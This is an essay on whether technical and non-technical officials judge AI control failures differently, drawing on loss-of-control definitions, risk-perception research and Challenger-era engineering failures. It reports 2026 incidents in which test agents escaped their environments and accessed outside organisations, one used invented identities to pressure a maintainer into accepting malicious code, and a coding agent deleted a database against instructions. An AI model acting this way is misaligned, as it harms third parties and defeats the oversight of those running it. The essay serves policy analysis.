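# Do technical and non-technical decision makers reason differently about AI control failures?

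## What an AI control failure is and who has to judge it

An AI control failure is an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits set by the people responsible for it. Most failures so far have been small. Parliaments and company boards have taken up the subject because of concern about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term covers anything from an incident that people eventually contain to a permanent, global catastrophe.

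Engineers build and test AI systems, but they are seldom the only people who decide what to do when one misbehaves. Decision makers are people who can commit an institution to a course of action, such as legislators, officials, regulators, board members and laboratory executives. Some are technical, meaning they have training or experience in building, testing or securing AI systems. Many come from law, administration or politics. Whom governments should appoint to oversee AI depends partly on whether the two groups reason differently about control failures, and whether either reasons better. Some people think technical expertise improves these judgments, while others think it introduces errors of its own. A third view is that a person's values, employer and specialism matter more than technical training.

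### Degrees of loss of control

No single definition of loss of control is generally accepted. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses the term for the dangers that arise when people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a consensus document by experts from many countries, uses it only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it much more broadly, to include a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

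Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied the two consensus definitions to a real case in which a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers this case, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the international one does not, because regaining control was simple. Two officials using different definitions could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether anyone had lost control.

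To get past this, Stix and colleagues sort events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They arrive at three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The deleted database is an example.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario, "CyberChain Reaction", an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People do pull the systems offline in the end, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
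- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The example is human extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government risk assessment, in which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in damage, and adjusted the figure for inflation. They score each scenario from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $550 trillion scores 100 and $1.4 billion scores 62. The scale is logarithmic, so a score ten points higher means roughly thirty times as much damage.

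Stix and colleagues drew 40 loss-of-control scenarios from the 130 works they reviewed, but only 12 were concrete enough for a damage estimate. Eight of these came out as Bounded, four as Strict and none as Deviation. From this, Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" should not cover Deviation, or any AI incident that had happened by the time they wrote. This inference is questionable, because people who write about AI catastrophe naturally describe catastrophes, and their choice of scenarios is weak evidence of where a concept ends. Stix and colleagues also used the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so an event that does little damage but is hard to stop has no place on their graph. They acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact and that some small deviations may be early signs of something larger. Still, the vocabulary is useful. "Loss of control" then means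 the Bounded and Strict degrees, and "control failure" also includes Deviation.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers. Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

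The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in its *Incident Report* that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security test. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a human maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It also stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed environment, since its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access.

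OpenAI disclosed two further incidents on the same day, 4 August. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, counted at least four such disclosures in a month. A day later Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing. CBS News, in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, described this as the third case in recent weeks. The tallies differ because Constantin counted disclosures of agents that escaped their tests, while CBS News counted cases of improper access to outside companies.

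People could also disagree about what kind of failure these were. Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what its makers want. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they did. AISI saw signs of new and potentially deceptive behaviour in its case, but could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

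All of these events look like Deviation on the Apollo scale by severity, but their persistence is less clear. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, trace OpenAI's missed chances back to late May. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI needed another week to work out what was happening. A single damage estimate cannot represent a failure that does modest damage but goes on for weeks.

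### Kinds of expertise

"Technical" covers several kinds of knowledge, and one person may not have them all. People who build models know how training shapes behaviour. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigators found cases in which training had rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environment, which a model builder would think to look for. Safety researchers study what a model did and why. Three of them, from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined the OpenAI incident for six days and had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to one of OpenAI's own models.

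Security operations is another kind of work, which involves watching networks, spotting intrusions and shutting them down. AISI learned of its incident because its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, not through monitoring built to watch the test itself. Risk analysis means estimating how often things go wrong and how much harm they do. People often count it as technical, but it doesn't require the ability to train a model. AISI's business is testing models, yet it admits to a lapse in risk analysis. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

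Non-technical decision makers bring their own expertise. Lawyers know what evidence a company must keep and who may be liable. The Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena within about five weeks of the first disclosure. People with crisis management experience are used to acting before they have all the facts and deciding whom to tell and in what order. Elected and appointed officials have to justify a decision to the people who will bear the consequences if it is wrong. Jackson and Ford's main complaint about the OpenAI investigation concerns this kind of accountability. OpenAI chose the investigators, limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and gave them no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. The investigators were among the most respected researchers in their field, but their skill could not change the terms of their work.

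The division is blurred. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) quotes Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, who sees the task increasingly as governing what authority AI agents have and which of their actions need approval. A civil servant with no technical training would recognise that as ordinary administrative work.

### Five places where two people can part

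Two people can agree on most of a problem and disagree at one step, so asking whether they "reason differently" is too coarse. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs, and a monitoring tool reports that the agent has connected to a computer outside the company. The tool could be faulty, the agent could have taken a harmless shortcut, or this could be the start of something serious. Two managers must decide whether to suspend the agent.

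Technical and non-technical decision makers may imagine different failures. If one pictures a software bug and the other an agent that is quietly collecting access, they are answering different questions until they notice the difference. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. According to its foreword, respondents were similarly divided over what form a loss of control would take and whether anyone would notice it in time. A manager who expects no visible signs will not be much reassured by a log that shows nothing unusual.

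Suppose both managers are considering the same failure, in which the agent goes on to disrupt the repair system. They can still disagree about how likely it is and how bad it would be. The first might put the probability at 0.5% and the second at 5%. One might count only the cost of restoring the system, while the other also counts the households left without power. If suspending the agent costs C and would prevent a failure that costs H, suspension pays on average when the probability of failure is greater than C/H. If C is £100,000 and H is £5 million, the threshold is 2%, so the first manager lets the agent run and the second suspends it. If the first manager comes to think the failure would cost £50 million, the threshold drops to 0.2%, and that manager suspends the agent too, even though their estimate is still 0.5%.

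The calculation assumes that a pound of expected loss is worth exactly a pound of saving. Many people reject that assumption when the harm falls on others. A manager who answers to the public might refuse to accept more than a 0.1% risk of cutting power to a hospital, however much the delay costs. That limit is the manager's acceptable risk, meaning the probability of harm that a person will tolerate for a given benefit, as distinct from the probability that the person expects. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey includes a historical example of the distinction. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether they were low enough to go ahead, which physics could not settle.

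Lastly, people who agree on all of this may still act differently. An engineer may know that the agent can keep working with its outside connections cut. A lawyer may know that the company has to notify someone. A junior manager may lack the authority to suspend anything.

OpenAI faced this choice in practice on 27 June 2026, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to AI agents under test. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The breach of Hugging Face followed two weeks later, and OpenAI has since conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A month after OpenAI's alert, AISI had one of its own and ended all its test runs within an hour. AISI's staff had quickly found plain evidence of malicious activity, and OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier had shown what such an alert might mean, so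 their decision to stop doesn't necessarily reflect better judgment. Technical staff appear to have made the first decision in both cases.

According to a New York Times account quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two OpenAI employees told executives months beforehand that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two sides clearly disagreed about what to do, but it is harder to tell why. The executives may have thought a breakout unlikely, or they may have thought it as likely as the employees did and accepted the risk to keep to the schedule. The account also does not include how much technical training the executives had, so it is not evidence of a divide between technical and non-technical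 people.

### What stands in for direct evidence

Very little research compares technical with non-technical officials directly. The ideal study would give the same warning to officials with and without technical training and record their answers at each of the five steps. The available studies are mostly surveys that compare AI experts with lay people. The experts are usually published AI researchers or AI professionals, who may not know the research on loss of control. The lay people have no professional training in the hazard and, unlike a minister or board member, no authority to commit an institution to a decision. A gap between these two groups may therefore be weak evidence of a gap between an engineer and a legislator on the same committee.

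Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed a more relevant group, which included policymakers and military planners as well as technical experts, but all of their respondents work in or around national security. Forecasting records can show who estimated probabilities well, but only for events whose outcome is already known, and they cannot show how much risk anyone should accept. Legislative hearings show what officials say in public. Simulated crises and citizens' panels most resemble real decisions, but the participants usually decide as a group, which makes it hard to tell how any one member's training affected the decision.

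## The view that technical expertise improves judgment

People who think expertise improves judgment base their argument partly on what specialists know and partly on research into older hazards, because few studies directly compare technical and non-technical officials.

Model builders know how training can go wrong, and security staff know what an intrusion looks like, so both may notice warning signs that other people would miss. Specialists can also check what a developer tells them. If a company blames an incident on a badly configured test, a regulator who can read the logs can see whether the configuration explains everything the model did, instead of having to take the company's word or hire someone.

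Specialists may also be less easily swayed by a vivid story. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, and that they exaggerate particular causes partly because those causes are memorable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, gives examples from this research: people overestimate deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimate deaths from strokes, asthma and diabetes. Sunstein thinks experts do better because they have more information, so any one memorable incident counts for less. In his view, officials use the heuristic as much as anyone, and elected officials also have to answer to alarmed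 voters. A legislator who has just read about AI agents breaking into a company might therefore concentrate on break-ins and overlook less vivid failures.

### How psychologists compared experts with the public

The best-known evidence for an expert advantage comes from the psychometric approach, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on numerical scales and look for patterns in the ratings. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein used it in *Rating the Risks* (1979) with three lay groups and a group of 15 experts from a mixture of fields. The lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters, university students, and members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people who do community work.

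Each participant ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. They gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts thought nuclear power was much less risky than the lay groups did, but they thought surgery, swimming, X-rays and electric power were riskier.

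Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein then found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 activities. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, cite a 1985 account of this work for the correlations between perceived risk and annual deaths, which were 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring these correlations shows that the death figures account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings and between 25% and 38% of the variation in the lay groups' ratings.

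The lay groups had reasons for departing from the death figures. The researchers asked people how many deaths each hazard would cause in an average year, and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of the time, had calculated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it happening in the coming year. The disagreement about nuclear power was therefore largely about its worst case rather than its record so far, and the same is true of disagreements about loss of control of AI.

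All four groups also rated the hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. Their ratings were similar, and all four rated nuclear power badly on nearly every quality. Lay judgments of risk closely followed how much people dreaded a hazard and how likely they thought an accident was to be fatal, while the experts' judgments followed none of the nine qualities. Because the qualities tended to be correlated, the researchers could reduce them to two factors, which Slovic's later article *Perception of Risk* (1987) made widely known. One is dread, which covers hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and out of control. The other is unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that seem new or poorly understood, or whose harm is delayed.

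The experts agreed that nuclear power was involuntary and potentially catastrophic, but they did not count these qualities as part of its risk. They seem to have taken "risk" to mean deaths per year. Their correlation of 0.92 is good evidence that they knew roughly how many people each hazard killed. The lay groups' lower correlations are much weaker evidence that those groups didn't know, because they may have been answering a broader question, even though the instructions mentioned the risk of dying.

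### The case for expert bodies

Slovic concluded that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, and that each side should respect the other's. Sunstein drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same research. People who believe that a hazard kills many others will probably also call it dreadful, so a link between dread and perceived risk doesn't show that dread raises perceived risk. Sunstein cites a ranking of 90 hazards in which people placed smoking ninth and marijuana 85th. Smoking is about as voluntary as using marijuana, and a simpler explanation for the gap is that people thought smoking killed far more users.

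Sunstein also draws on Howard Margolis, a critic of the psychometric approach, who argued that lay people often see the dangers of something without seeing its benefits. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove their asbestos, although experts thought the risk was small. When the parents learned that the work would close the schools for weeks, they changed their minds. On this account, the parents had the same values as the experts but had not considered the disadvantages of removing the asbestos.

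Governments that follow public fear may focus on the wrong risks. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's ranking of health risks with its own experts' ranking. The public's top five concerns included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, neither of which the experts rated as a high concern. The experts rated indoor radon highly, but it came near the bottom of the public's list. The agency noted that its policies and budget seemed to match the public's ranking better than the experts'.

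Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, proposed a remedy in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). As Sunstein describes it, a new body of risk specialists from many fields would move resources from small problems to large ones. Elected politicians could still overrule the specialists, but public opinion would set the government's priorities less directly. Sunstein, who wants governments to respond to people's values but not to their errors, supports the idea with two reservations. He says that some deaths, such as those involving great suffering, deserve more attention than others, and that a regulator cannot work well without public confidence.

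The two are hard to tell apart. At Breyer's confirmation hearing, Senator Joseph Biden said Americans already knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear power did, but feared reactors more anyway. He thought it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change people's cultural values. His objection is about which risks are acceptable, and skill at estimating probabilities does not answer it.

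Breyer's specialists would be risk analysts who compare risks across many fields, rather than AI experts in the usual sense. An AI oversight body on this model might include few people who had ever trained an AI system.

### How knowledge of AI affects reliance on it

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how knowledge of AI in particular affects two opposite errors. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice despite evidence in its favour. A manager who depends on software to monitor AI agents could make either error.

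About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation. The researchers described its source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

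Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined answers to two quiz questions with how much the person had heard about AI, their programming experience and their use of AI applications. Only 25 of 9,016 people got both questions right.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a middling background score relied on the AI most. They estimated that these people had a 25% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 20% for people with the lowest score and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. If the pattern holds for officials, those who have taken a short course on AI might trust a monitoring tool more than beginners or specialists would.

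The evidence for the fall is weaker than these figures make it look. The 16% is the estimate for a perfect score, but the highest actual score was 0.86. At that score, the published coefficients imply a chance of about 19%, almost the same as for someone with no background. It is also unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little", because reliance peaks near the average score of about 0.22 in the raw averages but at about 0.42 on the fitted curve. And the advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was sometimes the correct decision, and the curve doesn't show how often people relied on the AI wrongly.

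Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds where they could, versus 23% for the public. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was well tested, but testing made almost no difference to the public.

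The cadets will become officers, so they are closer to real decision makers than the public is. They also knew more about AI, but this may not be why they behaved differently. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance. People who are good at a task have less reason to take advice on it. The cadets' average background score, on a slightly different weighting, was 0.41, near the point on the earlier fitted curve where predicted reliance on AI is highest, yet they relied on it less than the public did. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. If they are right, an overseer may gain more from learning to ask how thoroughly a tool has been tested than from general knowledge of AI.

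### Doubts about the expert advantage

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared expert and lay judgments of risk. They found little evidence that experts judged risks differently from the public, or that they were more accurate. The lack of evidence on accuracy weakens the case for expert bodies more, but it does not show that experts were inaccurate, because hardly any of the studies had tested accuracy.

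Toxicologists, nuclear scientists and computer scientists generally saw less risk than the public did, but most of the studies did not compare either group's answers with the actual frequency of harm. The belief that experts are more accurate therefore rested largely on a study by Slovic and his co-workers in which experts and lay people rated 30 hazards. Wright and colleagues list several weaknesses in that work. It had only 15 experts, and nobody is likely to be an expert on all of mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. The researchers did not make clear to the lay groups that their accuracy would be judged against death rates. The experts also saw more risk than the lay groups in 26 of the 30 hazards, which conflicts with most later studies. The scoring may partly explain this, because the lowest score was fixed at 10 and the experts used a much wider range of numbers above it.

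Rowe and Wright also argue that the more recent studies confuse expertise with social and demographic differences. Sunstein reports that about 30% of white men rate almost all risks as very low, and these men tend to be richer and better educated than others. If an expert group contains many such men, it may differ from the public for reasons that have little to do with expert knowledge.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) later ran a fairer test in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*. They compared university students with life insurance underwriters, whose job is to assess people's risk of dying, by asking how often people die from various causes, without using the word "risk". The underwriters did only slightly better, on several measures. Both groups ranked the causes of death fairly well, but overestimated the chance of dying from them and underestimated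 how much deadlier some were than others.

Underwriters seldom find out whether they were right. Trainers compare a junior's judgments with those of senior colleagues, and a poor decision may come to light only when a customer dies twenty years into a policy. Wright and colleagues argue that experts estimate probabilities well when the task matches what they know and they get regular feedback. Weather forecasters have both, and they are very well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but have little reason to keep track of them, and they estimate the frequency of different hands no better than anyone else.

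Sunstein's *The Laws of Fear* was not a reply to Rowe and Wright, but it contains material for a defence of experts. It includes evidence that lay people get the facts wrong even when researchers ask directly about numbers of deaths. This supports the defence only a little, because the underwriters made similar errors. Toxicology is a better example. Many lay people agree that anyone exposed to a cancer-causing substance is likely to get cancer, and that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than artificial ones. Toxicologists overwhelmingly disagree. Their advantage is an understanding of how chemicals cause harm, which is different from skill at estimating how many deaths chemicals cause. Defenders could also say that even a small advantage in accuracy is worth having when a mistake would do great harm.

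For AI, this is a good reason to ask specialists how a system might fail and what would stop the failure, but a much weaker reason to prefer their estimate of how likely it is.

### Hazards without a death record

The comparison in *Rating the Risks* needed death figures, which varied in quality. For commercial aviation and handguns, the researchers had counts of known victims. For nuclear power, they had only calculated estimates, which they described as uncertain inferences about processes that people did not fully understand. They found no figures for five hazards, including food colouring.

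Only the counts of victims are independent of expert opinion. If experts' ratings of nuclear power match a calculated figure, the experts are agreeing with the other experts who calculated it. If that figure were far too low, the experts would look accurate because they shared the mistake, and members of the public who feared a much larger accident would look ignorant although they were right.

There is no count of deaths from loss of control of AI, and no accepted calculation of the risk. The damage figures that Stix and colleagues gave to published scenarios measure severity, not likelihood. Researchers can still ask engineers and legislators to rate the danger, and one psychometric study has covered 71 AI scenarios. Such ratings can show that the two groups differ, but without a record of outcomes they cannot show which group is closer to the truth.

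Without a record, experts also have little to learn from. Wright and colleagues warn that when hazardous events happen rarely or never, experts' estimates of the risk are suspect. Precautions make the problem worse, because if the electricity company suspends its repair agent, nobody finds out whether the agent would have done harm. Small failures are more common and provide feedback. An engineer can predict how often an agent will try to leave its test environment, then count the attempts in the next hundred runs. Forecasting records provide a similar check on predictions about AI in general. But someone who predicts small failures well may still be a poor judge of a permanent, global one, which could come about in a different way.

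Wright and colleagues give the example of BSE, or mad cow disease. In the early 1990s, experts had to estimate how likely people were to catch the disease from infected beef, with almost no evidence. British politicians quoted the experts' predictions selectively to reassure a frightened public, and the predictions of how many people would die were poor.

Estimates that can't be checked against outcomes can still be checked for coherence, meaning whether they obey the rules of probability. An expert who gives a 2% chance that an agent will escape, and a 3% chance that it will escape and cause a blackout, has made an error whatever happens. But coherent estimates can still be far too high or too low. In two earlier studies, Wright and other researchers found no link between how coherent people's estimates were and how well calibrated they were.

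## The view that technical expertise brings its own errors

Some critics accept that specialists know more, but doubt that they estimate probabilities better than other people and think that specialised knowledge leads to particular kinds of mistake. Comparing several people's answers partly cancels out random mistakes but not those that come from shared training, so hiring more specialists of the same kind would not remove the shared mistakes. The evidence concerns car mechanics, physicists, rocket engineers and chess players rather than AI, so applying it to loss of control requires inference.

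### Causes missing from the list

Engineers often use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system could fail. They put the failure at the top, draw branches for its possible causes, estimate how likely each cause is, and combine the estimates. The method depends on having the right branches, because engineers can't estimate the likelihood of a cause they haven't thought of.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment by the same three researchers, which tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. The 93 students who saw the full tree put 7.8% under "other".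 Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, to which the first group had given 39% of failures. If the second group had allowed for the missing branches, they would have put about 47% under "other". They put 14% there and gave the battery, fuel system and engine larger shares than the first group had.

The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Going by the answers of the 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, the 16 who saw the shortened one should have put 44% under "other", but they put 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for the students. Experience seems to have helped, though the groups were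 small and the mechanics still missed more than half of the correction.

The correct answers in this experiment came from other participants, not from garage records, so the experiment shows that people's estimates depend on how the diagram is drawn, not that either group was wrong about cars. The mechanics were also judging someone else's tree and may have assumed that its author had included the main causes. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) considered three possible explanations for the error: credibility, availability and ambiguity.

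Suppose the electricity company's safety team lists every way it can think of for the repair agent to escape control, and the listed causes add up to a 3% chance. If unlisted causes make up 40% of the total risk, the listed causes make up the other 60%, so the true risk is 3% / 0.6, or 5%. An analyst who allows only 10% for unlisted causes gets 3% / 0.9, or about 3.3%. If suspending the agent is worthwhile when the risk is above 4%, the analyst will wrongly let it run, even though the estimates for all the listed causes are correct.

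In some real projects, the missing share has been much larger than 40%. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compared the known risks of several technologies with the total risk that later accidents and analysis revealed. They estimate that just before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, the real risk of losing a shuttle crew was about five times what a detailed analysis would have given at the time. Causes that people did not know about or underestimated therefore made up about 80% of the risk. At that ratio, the safety team's 3% would become 15%. The early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets had a ratio of about ten. The American Delta rocket had almost no gap, because its designers started from an earlier rocket and replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

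The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in every 20,000 years of nuclear reactor operation. Three occurred in roughly the first 15,000 years, about four times the predicted rate, though three accidents are too few for a precise ratio. Two of the three involved causes that analysts had omitted. The study left out the poor control-room instruments that contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, and risk analyses of the time did not cover the kind of operator error that led to Chernobyl.

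Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding about four times the known risk for a new technology if a hierarchical organisation develops it under significant time pressure and cares at least as much about cost or schedule as about safety. Some AI companies may fit that description. Most of the data behind the suggestion comes from spaceflight, so applying the same multiplier to an AI agent would be a guess.

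Slovic and colleagues list several causes of failure that technical experts have overlooked, and an AI engineer might leave out the same kinds. They include human error and "common-mode failures", in which one event disables several safeguards that are supposed to be independent. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Similarly, if a company uses one AI model to monitor another, both might have the same weakness. An engineer might also list the software flaws that would let an agent escape but forget that it could talk a person into helping, as the agent in AISI's test tried to do.

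### Error ranges that are too narrow

If a physicist gives a range with 98% confidence, the true value should fall outside it only about 2% of the time. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked how often this happened with published measurements in physics. According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside the 98% range. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the proportion ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

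Physicists were measuring things that already existed, with good instruments, and colleagues could check their work. A likely explanation is that they could see how much their readings varied but not a fault that shifted every reading in the same direction. If so, their error ranges left out a source of error, just as a fault tree with missing branches leaves out causes of failure.

Engineers have done worse when they had to rely more on judgment. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, all seven would have missed only once in 128 times. But they were all predicting the same embankment,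 so they may have shared a mistaken assumption.

The physicist John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, argued in 1976 that nuclear plants were so complex that a safety analysis was quite likely to contain a serious error, which made the tiny probabilities it produced meaningless. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the real figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. The same arithmetic would apply to a laboratory that calculated a one-in-a-million chance of losing control of a model.

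A researcher who puts the chance of permanent loss of control between 0.1% and 1% may therefore have chosen too narrow a range. This is an inference from physics and engineering, and it doesn't show which way the researcher is wrong. Overconfidence can lead someone to dismiss a real danger or to be too sure that disaster is coming. In Issues in Science and Technology, Fischhoff points out that some experts know how much they know and others do not. He says the only way to find out is to record explicit statements of confidence and compare them with what happens, which nobody can do for a permanent loss of control.

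### Growing used to warnings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints in its booster rockets. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rings or leaked past them, which the design did not allow for, but the shuttles had come back safely.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes how officials reasoned about the damage. The gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which a test ring failed, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect the beam to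 crack at all.

Feynman found a similar drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. NASA argued that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights. Feynman accepted that this might be true, but doubted that anyone knew it with enough certainty.

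The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. In *System Effects*, she explains why people did not recognise the warnings they received as warnings. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because they happened in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected a repeat. Others came so often that they seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. Vaughan rejects Feynman's picture of people relying on past success as if playing Russian roulette. In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes, she writes that "engineering analysis of damage" and later successful flights convinced the people involved that it was safe to fly.

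Their growing confidence did not reflect growing safety. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used three decades of flight experience to reconstruct the risk at different points in the programme, and found that it had hardly fallen over the first 25 flights. NASA had not dealt with the main sources of danger, which became apparent only after accidents. The pattern recurred in 2003, when a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Foam had been coming off for years, and soon after the accident the programme manager held up a piece and said, "We were comfortable with it."

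Technical expertise contributed to both accidents because experts produced the analyses that made the damage look acceptable, and outside reviewers had to rely on those analyses. NASA's safety panel seldom heard about a problem unless project engineers had called it serious. But Vaughan does not blame expertise alone, because NASA was also short of money and under pressure to keep to its launch schedule. It did stop flights for problems it recognised as clear threats. An organisation with the same engineers but under less pressure might have acted differently.

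People who test AI models could become used to warnings in a similar way. An engineer who sees agents probe the limits of their test environment every week may stop finding it remarkable, while a board member hearing about it for the first time is alarmed. AISI was slow to reconsider open internet access, which it had accepted with earlier models, and this looks a little like the same problem. But one admitted lapse doesn't show that technical staff are especially prone to it, and an outsider who treated every anomaly as an emergency would also be a poor judge.

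### Familiar answers

Experience can also make it harder to see a problem in a new way. In the theoretical article *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane (2010) calls this cognitive entrenchment, in which a person's ways of organising knowledge about a field have become very stable. Dane argues that entrenchment depends on a person's working environment and focus of attention as well as on expertise, so experts can avoid it.

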